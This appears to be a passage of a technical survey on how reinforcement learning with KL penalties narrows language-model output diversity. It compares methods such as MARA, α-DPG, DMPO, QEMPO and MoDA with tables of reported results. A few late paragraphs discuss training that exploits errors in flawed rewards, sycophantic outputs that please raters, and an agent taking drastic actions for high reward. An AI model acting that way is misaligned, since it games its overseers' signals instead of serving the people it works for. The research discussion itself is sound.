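Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with verifiable rewards mainly makes models faster at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and that it can reduce the number of problems solved when many attempts are sampled per problem (large k). Cui and colleagues agree that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but attribute it to the narrowing of the model's outputs, which developers could prevent, rather than to reinforcement learning itself. On this view, the drop at large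 k is a side effect of particular training settings. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models failed on problems their reference models had solved, which is compatible with either view.

The table, from a comparison by Yu and colleagues, shows how much the training method affects pass@64 on MATH500 and the share of the base model's effective number of strategies that the trained model keeps. Clip-Cov, like KL-Cov, limits updates on tokens with high covariance. DAPO and EP-GRPO are other variants of GRPO.

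| Method | Pass@64, 3B | Strategies kept, 3B | Pass@64, 7B | Strategies kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.8% | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 93.0% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 91.2% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 93.2% | 96.0% | none reported | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 93.2% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 85.6% | 83.7% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

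Each problem counts for 0.2 percentage points, so most of the smaller model's results differ from the base model's by only a few problems. The exception is GTPO, with a loss equivalent to 36 problems. For the larger model, no method beat the base model, and GRPO lost the equivalent of nine problems. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this pattern is suggestive at best because there were only five or six trained models at each size. Pass@64 was also so close to its maximum that the test could hardly have detected a gain.

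Results are less favourable with longer training and harder problems. Huang and colleagues trained models for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Without a KL penalty, the models did better on tests similar to the training problems, but their pass@k fell severely on Apex 2025, a much harder set. A small loss on familiar problems may therefore hide a larger one on problems where the correct method was rare before training.

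Pass@k is also less reliable at large k, because automatic checks usually cover only the final answer, so lucky guesses count as correct. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly would have about a 6% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 64 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Base models with more varied wrong answers benefit more from lucky guesses. If the two curves cross only at very large k, this is therefore weak evidence of lost reasoning ability unless someone has also checked the reasoning behind the correct answers.

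## Objectives designed to keep diversity

For a pass-or-fail reward, the target distribution π_β at small β is nearly the reference model π0 with its wrong answers removed. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, consider this filtered distribution the right target because it is the closest to π0 of all distributions that give only correct answers. They attribute the loss of diversity to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_β), between the trained model π and the target. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target itself, and the two explanations have led to different remedies.

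### Is the divergence or the target at fault?

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it penalizes omissions lightly. Suppose a trained model never produces a set of outputs that holds half of the target's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion. Its reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while its forward KL is infinite. The objective multiplies the reverse KL by β, so at β = 0.001 the penalty for the omission is 0.0007 units of reward.

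GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook intuition about reverse and forward KL comes from a special case, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL places the curve on one peak, and forward KL stretches it over both. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, the two divergences lead to the same solution, because each reaches zero only when the model matches the target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) had already stated in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the same model minimises every divergence if the target can be represented, although some divergences may be easier to minimise by gradient descent. If the target cannot be represented, the best model depends on the divergence.

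Kruszewski and colleagues accept this condition, since they blame the divergence only when the network can represent a limited set of distributions. To separate the effect of the network's limits from that of the course of training, they suggest that future work start training with forward KL and move gradually to reverse KL. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained with reverse KL throughout, the course of training would matter.

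Separate evidence comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient, to first order, when the student is close to the teacher. The choice matters only when the two differ substantially. For forward KL, they prove that a student with the usual softmax output layer ends training with

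H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student),

where all three terms are averages over contexts. At the optimum, scaling all the student's logits up or down by a small factor cannot improve the fit. This is only possible if the student's average surprisal is the same on the teacher's tokens as on its own, so the cross-entropy equals the student's entropy. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore has higher average entropy than the teacher.

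Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations with a small student, it usually pushed entropy below the teacher's, but it raised entropy when the student had far too many contexts to fit. With few contexts, students trained with either direction of KL ended close to the teacher's entropy. In their language-model experiments, students that trained on their own outputs had low entropy, which they attribute to reverse KL rather than to the use of those outputs.

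These results support Kruszewski and colleagues when a model cannot match its target, and GX-Chen and colleagues when it can. They do not resolve the question for reward training, because a distilled student is trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, while a reward-trained model gets one noisy score per output.

### The "1 or 2" experiment

The experiment with two equally rewarded answers, mentioned earlier, is a simple test of both accounts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds, and most runs reached an average reward close to 1. All but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model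 was also more likely to produce.

The target alone does not explain this result. If the base model gave 1 four times as often as 2, a perfectly trained model would still give 2 a fifth of the time. The target also cannot explain why some collapsed runs settled on 2, the less likely number.

Limited network capacity cannot be the explanation either. A split between two numbers is easy to represent, and the same network learned to give both about equally often when GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward but kept the reverse KL penalty.

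The explanation also has to include the course of training. As described earlier, ordinary gradients favour the likelier of two equally rewarded answers, and sampling noise can push the model towards either one. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. With an 80–20 target and β = 0.001, a model that always gives 1 scores only 0.0002 below the optimum. Both accounts explain part of the collapse, since reverse KL penalises an omission only lightly, a small β reduces that penalty further, and a lopsided target starts the model close to collapse.

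### Changing the target

The remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target treats all good outputs equally. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good output. Among the good outputs in a batch, the one with the highest probability under π0 becomes the anchor z. Every good output y then receives the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π0(z) − log π0(y)],

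and outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. A good output thus earns a bonus of β for each nat by which its surprisal exceeds the anchor's. As shown earlier, this is exactly what makes all good outputs equally likely under the target.

In the example of the four metaphors about time, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of τ = 0.9, the river and the thief both qualify, and the river is the anchor. The thief's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.029, and the target gives each of the two a probability of 0.499. Entropy is 0.70 nats, compared with 0.54 under the ordinary target. The average original reward falls from 0.977 to 0.949 because the method ignores differences in reward above the threshold, though the average over good outputs cannot fall below τ. With a pass-or-fail reward, the average does not fall, because the method does not lower the reward of any correct answer.

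MARA's bonus also cancels part of the KL penalty. The penalty on an output y is β[log π(y) − log π0(y)]. For good outputs, the bonus removes the log π0(y) term, which leaves an entropy bonus with weight β. In the "1 or 2" task, this pulls the model towards an even split about as weakly as the ordinary penalty pulls it towards the base model's ratio. Yet many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. Changing the target was therefore enough to prevent collapse in those runs, which suggests that the uneven target had contributed to it.

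Giving every good text equal probability is a questionable aim when outputs are long. Suppose a normal solution has a surprisal of 200 nats under π0 and a rambling one that also passes the check has 1,000. At β = 0.001, the rambling solution gets a bonus of 0.8, which nearly doubles its reward. There are also far more strange texts than normal ones, so a target that gives all passing texts equal probability would put most of its probability on strange ones. Xiao and colleagues' uniform reference model had the same problem. In practice, MARA avoids it only if training never finds such texts or the reward is lower for them.

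GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and tested it on creative questions. The table compares MARA, with a reverse or a forward KL penalty, to two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. The test reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
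|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The clearest gain in diversity is in wording. Embedding diversity stayed below the base model's and did not exceed GRPO's. The number of functionally distinct answers was about two standard errors higher with the forward penalty than with RLOO, but the increase with the reverse penalty was well within the margin of error. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues claim better diversity "with no loss in quality". The test reward supports this claim, although the training reward was slightly lower than with RLOO.

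MARA was also tested on a model that designs drug molecules, with a reward that combines how strongly a molecule is predicted to bind to its target protein and how easily chemists could make it. On the first task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, the standard algorithm. MARA had higher yields in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in two. Broader structural variety did not improve, and on one measure it fell from 67 to 59 in that task.

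### Changing the divergence

A developer who accepts the filtered target can still choose how to approach it. Distributional policy gradients, a method from 2019, minimise the forward KL between an explicit target p and the model. Drawing samples from p is impractical, so the method draws outputs from the current model and weights each one by p(y)/π(y). Go and colleagues generalised this to the f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The gradient is

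∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y)],

so −f′(π(y)/p(y)) takes the place of the reward. They compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, which ranged from reducing gender bias to writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL, often did well.

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one is a different approach. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the trained model may not cover the target's full range.

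α-DPG, the method of Kruszewski and colleagues, uses a single parameter α to move between forward KL, at α = 0, and reverse KL, as α approaches 1. The target p is π0 restricted to correct answers, and the substitute reward is

[(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α).

In training they drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and cap the rest at 10 for stability. If we add 1 to every reward, which has no effect on training, a wrong answer has a reward of 0 and a correct answer whose probability equals its target has a reward of 1. A correct answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its target has a reward of 1.005 at α = 0.999, 10 at α = 0.5 and 11 at α = 0.25, where the cap applies. A low α thus rewards the model for restoring rare correct answers, provided they are still common enough to be sampled.

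Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many of the 200 theorems changed status. A theorem is "easy" if at least 80% of attempts succeed and "unsolved" if none do.

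| Training method | Became easy | Solved before, unsolved after | Unsolved before, solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

No method tested was best at both pass@1 and pass@256. GRPO without a penalty had a high pass@1, but the base model overtook it at 16 attempts. α-DPG with low α had the highest pass@256, and with α of at least 0.995 it matched the pass@1 of the reinforcement learning methods. The target is the same for all values of α and is always correct, so the lower pass@1 at low α comes from how training approximates the target.

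The comparison is stronger evidence against omitting the KL penalty than against using reverse KL. GRPO with β = 0.1 (second row) minimises reverse KL to a target that keeps the proportions among correct answers, and it lost only three theorems, as few as α-DPG with α = 0.25. The heavy losses came from GRPO without a penalty, whose objective has the same value for every distribution over correct answers. α-DPG with α = 0.25 still did better than penalised GRPO on pass@256, so the choice of divergence may also matter.

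Lean checks whole proofs, so each additional theorem counted as solved has a correct proof. Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of lemmas and proof commands, which tended to be higher when pass@256 was higher and lower when pass@1 was higher. They measured it across all 256 attempts, so some of the variety comes from failed proofs. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model, and that the method is unstable at low α without the cap.

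### FlowRL and matching within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, agree that reverse KL is at fault. They extend the criticism to FlowRL, a method by Zhu and colleagues that trains a model to sample outputs in proportion to the exponential of their reward. FlowRL learns an estimate of the normalising constant Z to compare the model with this target. Li and colleagues argue that it still minimises reverse KL, because nobody can sample from the target directly, and so remains prone to collapse. This criticism depends on the earlier dispute, because the direction of the KL makes no difference if the network can represent FlowRL's target and training reaches it.

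Their own method, DMPO, compares distributions within the group of outputs that GRPO samples for each prompt. The target distribution gives output i a share p_i proportional to exp(r_i/a), where r_i is the output's reward and a is a temperature. The model's share q_i is proportional to e raised to the output's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the average of (p_i − q_i)², multiplied by a weight, to the GRPO loss. Li and colleagues present this squared error as a stable substitute for forward KL, whose gradient can become extremely large when q_i is close to zero. They justify the substitution on the grounds that the two are similar when p and q are close, but in that case the squared error is just as similar to reverse KL.

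Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also makes the constraint weak. Suppose two correct answers of 500 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.4. The first is e⁵⁰ times as likely as the second, so the model will almost never produce the second. Yet their shares q_i are 0.525 and 0.475, close to the even split that is the target for equal rewards, and the squared error is only 0.0006. Li and colleagues claim that a perfect match makes the model sample in proportion to exp(r/a), but this does not hold for whole outputs because the averaging changes which distribution minimises the loss.

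The reported results measure solution quality and show no loss of reward. On hard optimisation problems such as planning routes, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. Li and colleagues report smaller gains in mathematics and on other tasks. They interpret the better solutions as a sign of continued exploration, which is plausible, but better solutions are indirect evidence of diversity in ideas or correct solutions.

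### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues proposed in 2025, under the name Soft Preference Learning, to give the entropy and cross-entropy terms of the KL penalty different weights. If a is the weight on entropy and b the weight on cross-entropy, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a).

Setting a = b = β gives the usual target. A larger a flattens the reference model's distribution. If b is half of a, a correct answer that was 1,000 times rarer than another correct answer under the reference model becomes only about 32 times rarer. Choosing a = b + α also cancels a typicality bias of strength α, because it returns the power of π0 to 1.

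Flattening also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose one sensible next token has a probability of 0.999 and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.001. Taking the square root of every probability and rescaling gives the nonsensical tokens 88% of the total, while using a power of 0.9 gives them only 0.6%. The reward has to penalise nonsense strongly if b is much smaller than a.

Pan and colleagues go further with QEMPO, described earlier, which maximises entropy subject to a minimum average reward and does not include π0 in its target. They also propose QEMPO-KL, which adds a KL limit. Its optimum has the same form as the formula above, with b smaller than a, so it differs from Soft Preference Learning mainly in how the developer sets the weights, although Pan and colleagues present it as a different method.

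The table shows their results after training on preference data. The first number in each cell is an average of diversity in vocabulary, meaning and syntax, and the second is GPT-4o's score for answer quality.

| Model | Ordinary KL penalty | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
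| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

Soft Preference Learning gave the most diversity on Qwen2.5-7B and the least on Llama-3.1-8B, where quality also dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to treating the two terms separately. QEMPO-KL also treats them separately, and its quality fell on both Llama models. Poorly chosen weights could explain the results equally well. The results are also weak evidence against Soft Preference Learning because they come from researchers proposing a competing method.

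QEMPO had higher diversity than the ordinary penalty on all four models, with no loss of quality. Diversity rose in both vocabulary (by 1.1 to 3.8 points) and meaning (by 0.9 to 1.8 points). It is less clear whether the theory explains these gains, because training lasted only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, which would keep the model near its starting point even without π0 in the objective.

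When Pan and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with fresh samples, entropy sometimes rose too far and the reward collapsed, as expected without π0. They solved this by applying the entropy term only to correct outputs. Pass@1 was then about the same as with the ordinary penalty, and pass@k was higher at large k, especially on harder problems. This suggests that the model produced more varied correct solutions, or at least had some chance of success on more problems.

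### A penalty on correct answers only

Huang and colleagues keep the proportions of π0 but remove the part of the KL penalty that limits accuracy. Their conditional KL penalty measures only the divergence between the trained model's distribution over correct answers and the reference model's. Raising the pass rate doesn't increase the penalty as long as the proportions among correct answers stay the same. For any positive β, the optimum is therefore the filtered distribution that Kruszewski and colleagues also target.

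If π0 solves a problem 1% of the time, the ordinary target at β = 0.3 solves it 22% of the time, while the target of the conditional penalty solves it 100% of the time.

To apply the penalty, the training program calculates log[π(y)/π0(y)] for each correct answer in a group, subtracts the average over the correct answers, and lowers each answer's reward by β times the result. Suppose three correct answers have log-ratios of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1, which average 1.2. At β = 0.1, their rewards change by −0.08, −0.03 and +0.11, so the only reward that rises is that of the answer whose probability has grown least relative to π0.

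In tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, a conditional penalty with coefficient 1 preserved entropy among correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. The conditional penalty also gave better pass@k on three test sets than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. Some entropy was still lost, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the parameters that different outputs share. They measured the entropy of whole texts, so their measure includes variation in wording within a single method of solution.

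The penalty protects diversity least on hard problems. It has no effect unless a group contains at least two correct answers, and its expected strength is proportional to the number of correct answers minus one. With a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, only about 6% of groups contain two or more correct answers. Rare methods for solving hard problems may therefore disappear before the penalty can do much to preserve them.

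### Rewarding diversity directly

Instead of changing how the objective treats π0, a developer can pay the model for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to answer the same prompt in six numbered roles. The instructions say only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, with no description of a character. Each answer earns a reward for quality plus a diversity reward,

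d(y_i) = min over j ≠ i of (1 − cos(e_i, e_j))/2,

where e_i is the embedding of answer i. The minimum means that an answer earns little if even one of the other five resembles it. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting discourage cheap ways of being different.

Answers below a quality threshold earn no diversity reward. The threshold equals the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3.5, which is below the average of 5. The threshold therefore excludes poor answers but can admit mediocre ones.

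MoDA's reward for an answer depends on the other answers in its group, so the exponential formula for a fixed reward does not give the optimum. The reward favours a set of acceptable answers that are far apart in meaning. Much of this diversity depends on the roles. With N equally likely roles, the choice of role can add at most log N to the entropy, or 1.79 nats for six roles. Any further increase must come from variation within each role. A user who omits the role gets the model's standard behaviour, which suits questions with one right answer but leaves ordinary single prompts without the added diversity.

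The trained model gave 40 different shades of blue when asked 100 times to name one, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Its embedding diversity on open-ended prompts was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, the strongest competing method. Its average accuracy on seven general tests was also 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's, so quality did not visibly suffer. Embedding diversity is a favourable test for this model because the training reward was based on something close to embedding distance. The number of shades is more convincing evidence of distinct ideas, although it comes from a single prompt.

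DARLING multiplies an answer's quality and diversity scores, so an answer needs both to score well. DivPO applies direct preference optimisation to pairs in which the preferred answer is diverse and above a quality threshold. DQO gives every answer in a group the same diversity score, based on a determinant, so an original answer gets no more credit for diversity than a copy.

Training on pass@k rewards a group of k answers if at least one is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 8, the slope is 7.5 when p is 1% but only 0.06 when p is 50%, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. The reward doesn't increase for a second correct answer, so a model that always repeats one correct answer still earns the maximum. In the Lean experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, this reward left pass@1 almost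 unchanged but improved pass@256, which means the model could prove more theorems when given 256 attempts at each.

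## Whether a trained model should keep its entropy

Methods for preserving diversity assume that a trained model's outputs should be diverse. Yet if a reward ranked outputs perfectly, a model that always gave the best one would get the highest possible score. Korbak and colleagues argue that such a model would still be wrong, and that the KL penalty makes more sense as part of Bayesian inference than as a limit on reward maximisation.

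### The target distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before considering the evidence. It multiplies the prior by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. The target formula has the same form, with the reference model π0 as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood up to a constant factor, and the target π_β as the posterior.

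The evidence can be that a judge accepted the output. Suppose the judge accepts each output with the same probability as the filtering procedure that samples from the target. In the example of the four metaphors about time at β = 0.1, someone who knew only that the judge had accepted an output of π0 should then assign probability 0.78 to the output being about a river, the same probability the river has under the target.

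Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution in a convenient family. Here the distance is KL(π‖π_β), which falls whenever the penalised objective J rises, as shown earlier.

Korbak and colleagues say the main advantage of this view is that it separates choosing a posterior from approximating it. If a dialogue system must never swear, the developer can set the likelihood to 0 for texts that contain a curse and to 1 for all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of the clean texts unchanged. The developer can then approximate this posterior by training the model or by discarding outputs that contain a curse. Filtering could therefore be used to test a posterior before training. If the filtered outputs are already monotonous, the problem is the choice of posterior, and a better training algorithm will not fix it.

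Korbak and colleagues also argue that KL divergence, rather than reward maximisation, explains why RLHF works. They say that maximising reward alone ruins the text, whereas generative distributional control performs about as well as RLHF by minimising a forward KL, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Results from training on verifiable rewards have since weakened the claim that maximising reward alone ruins the text. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

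A weaker form of the argument may survive, because stopping a run early can limit the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty, as Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Interactions with other approaches*. They cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal Bayesian result extends to such implicit limits. As shown earlier, it extends to early stopping with natural gradients, but not with ordinary gradients.

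### What the reward is evidence of

The Bayesian formula works for almost any reward, but the reward determines what the posterior is about. Suppose a model answers a factual question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and these shares fairly express its uncertainty. It then gets new evidence that is three times as likely if B is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B should rise to 67%. If the reward is the log-likelihood of the evidence, the target at β = 1 gives B this probability.

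At β = 0.1, B's share is 99.997%. That would be correct after ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, but there was only one. In general, setting β = 1/k counts the same evidence k times.

Now suppose that B is merely the friendlier answer and earns a reward of 1, while A earns 0. At β = 0.5 the target gives B 83%. This is a valid posterior for which answer a judge of friendliness accepted, but not for which answer is true. The output distribution represents uncertainty about the answer only if π0 already did, the reward is the log-likelihood of evidence about the answer, and β is 1.

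A small β is not a mistake if the developer wants to specify behaviour rather than infer a fact. When the reward is fitted to human comparisons of two answers, setting β = 1/k amounts to requiring k randomly chosen people to agree. If two answers are equally likely before training and 60% of people prefer one of them, then an answer chosen by all of ten people is the more popular one with probability 98.3%. A model trained with β = 0.1 therefore gives the more popular answer 98.3% of the time. A developer may want this strict a standard, but the model's near-certainty then does not reflect how divided people are.

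Hubinger and colleagues want to use language models as predictors, so for them it matters which condition the reward imposes. The condition is clear when the reward is 1 whenever a simulated camera image contains a cat, but unclear when the reward is for images that people find beautiful. In the second case, the model might predict a more beautiful world, images that suit the rater's taste, or the work of a sycophant who wants the rater's approval, and all three could earn the same reward.

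One proposal is to ask people how likely an output is to have some property, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If raters consider one text 90% likely to be harmless and another 45%, the target distribution at β = 1 doubles the odds of the first relative to the second. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1,024, so the proposal works as intended only if the developer also sets β to 1.

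Developers have often chosen β for other reasons. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a desired KL divergence and used a controller to raise β when the model had moved too far and lower it when the model had not moved far enough. This made runs comparable, but the weight of the evidence then depended on how far the model had moved. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings.

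They also note that the Bayesian view had yet to explain why average reward in RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to √KL. The posterior does predict this if rewards under π0 are roughly normally distributed, because it then reaches the square-root limit exactly.

### The case for always giving the best output

Randomness cannot raise the average reward when each output has a fixed reward, so it is hard to defend a general rule that a model should sometimes give outputs other than the best one, even when the reward is perfect. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, and the evidence gives the first a 70% chance of being the one that works and the second a 30% chance. Always choosing the first succeeds 70% of the time, while choosing at random with those same probabilities succeeds only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

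In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a full distribution even in tasks such as translation. A developer can use it to measure the model's uncertainty, and the model's most likely output is often poor. In question answering, for example, sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer can work much better than taking the single most likely solution.

The second reason does not count against reward maximisation. Suppose one solution that ends in the answer 5 has a probability of 0.05, and a thousand solutions that end in 7 have a probability of 0.0006 each. The most likely text gives 5, although the model answers 7 in 60% of cases. Training a model to maximise a sound reward for correctness would not favour 5 on that account, because the reward does not depend on how likely the text was.

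A developer who wants diversity can include it in the reward, but the best behaviour may still not be random. Suppose exactly one of three methods solves a problem, the chances that it is the first, second or third are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the model has two attempts.

| Way of choosing the two attempts | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| The first method twice | 50% |
| Independent draws in proportion to 50, 40 and 10 | 65% |
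| Independent draws from the best possible distribution | 68% |
| The first method, then the second | 90% |

The last row has no entropy. Its reward goes to a second attempt that solves the problem after the first has failed, so the model needs access to the first attempt. Randomness helps here only if the model lacks that access. Even then, the best distribution differs from the original, because it uses the first method 56% of the time and the second 44%, and never uses the third.

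From this perspective, staying close to π0 is a practical device that keeps training from settling too early and gives a reward model time to adapt as the outputs change. But there is little reason to expect π0 to have the right amount of diversity, because the variety of internet text did not arise to provide ten usefully different answers to a request.

### Flawed rewards and predictive models

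The case for a model without entropy is strongest when the reward is correct. If feedback remains unreliable on difficult questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, staying close to π0 limits how far training can exploit the errors. The reward model then has to be accurate mainly on text that resembles human writing, because π0 already makes most other text improbable. But Kwa and colleagues showed that this protection can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

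This is an argument for a small KL divergence, which is different from high entropy, because a model can preserve its entropy and still start producing strange text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reference model struggles when the model learns from its own fresh outputs, although SimPO, which also has no reference model, succeeds on a fixed set of comparisons.

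*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar case for models that act in the world. A model trained by small updates would be unlikely to blow up a building to get someone out of a fire quickly, even if the expected reward were high, unless similar actions had succeeded before. The post also raises the objection that the distribution over outcomes should change little, rather than the distribution over actions.

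If the environment responds to actions in the same way before and after training, the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence between outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between actions. A limit on the divergence between actions therefore also limits the divergence between outcomes, but it is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. A model that rewrites its comments in a new style may diverge by many nats without affecting any outcome, while 1 nat is enough to raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to nearly 10%.

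Another reply is that the developer may want a predictor rather than a decision-maker. In that case the KL penalty is part of the goal, because a good predictor of an uncertain world has to spread its probability across possible outcomes. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* recommends a more direct method. Developers place a human rating before each training text, train the model to predict the text that follows, and later prompt it with a high rating to get an answer. The model is then meant to reproduce the range of answers that people rated highly.

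The developer can also ask for a high rating that people regularly achieve, which makes the model less likely to exploit the raters' biases. The post concedes that this prediction problem is harder and that performance tends to be worse. It also says that variety probably matters less for a system that acts in the world than for one that produces text.

Hubinger and colleagues also want a predictor, but they suggest that some mode collapse might make a model safer. Pre-training in effect minimises the forward KL from human text to the model, which penalises the model only lightly for producing text that no person would write. Some of π0's entropy is therefore error, which reward training can remove, although the target distribution still includes any such text that the reward does not penalise.

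### Uses that need variety and uses that do not

When a request has one best answer, such as the shortest route through a maze, a model that reliably finds it doesn't need any entropy. But developers rarely know every future use of a model, and they can reduce randomness later by lowering the sampling temperature. Restoring lost alternatives is harder, because raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. This favours keeping some entropy, though there is a trade-off, since no method in the theorem-proving experiments described earlier was best at both a single attempt and 256 attempts.

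Drawing many samples and checking each one requires some variety, but entropy per token does not reliably show whether a model has the right kind of variety. The table shows Jin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on mathematics. The mathematics columns are averages over five tests, and the last column is for IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training method | Entropy per token (nats) | Average accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, instructions |
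|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none reported | 20.4% | 68.4% | 80.5% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, higher upper clipping threshold | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 66.2% |
| GRPO without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 62.1% |

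On mathematics, the models with the least entropy had the lowest pass@64 after training, but entropy above about 0.2 nats brought no further gain. On instructions, every trained model had a lower pass@64 than the base model, and the two with the most entropy had the lowest. Across training, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 on the mathematics tests, and was −0.19 on programming and −0.32 on instructions. The extra entropy evidently did not add useful alternatives on every task.

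Creative work provides a better argument for randomness. If a million people each ask for a metaphor about time and the model always compares time to a river, each person may be satisfied, but together they receive only one idea. A reward computed on one output at a time cannot measure this loss. A developer could reward variety across users, but a model that does not know what it told other users can vary its answers only by choosing at random or by basing the choice on details of the request.

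When people disagree on a question, one answer can describe several views. A model that always gives the same answer, explaining both sides of a 60–40 split, has no entropy over outputs, but it may inform each reader better than a model that picks one side at random.

A model needs entropy for exploration only while training continues. If it tries a method once in 50 attempts, about 15% of groups of eight samples contain that method. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, fewer than 1% do, and training can hardly reinforce the method even if a new task makes it the best one. A model that developers plan to adapt to other tasks therefore needs to keep this entropy, unlike a final model that nobody will train again.

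### Expressing uncertainty
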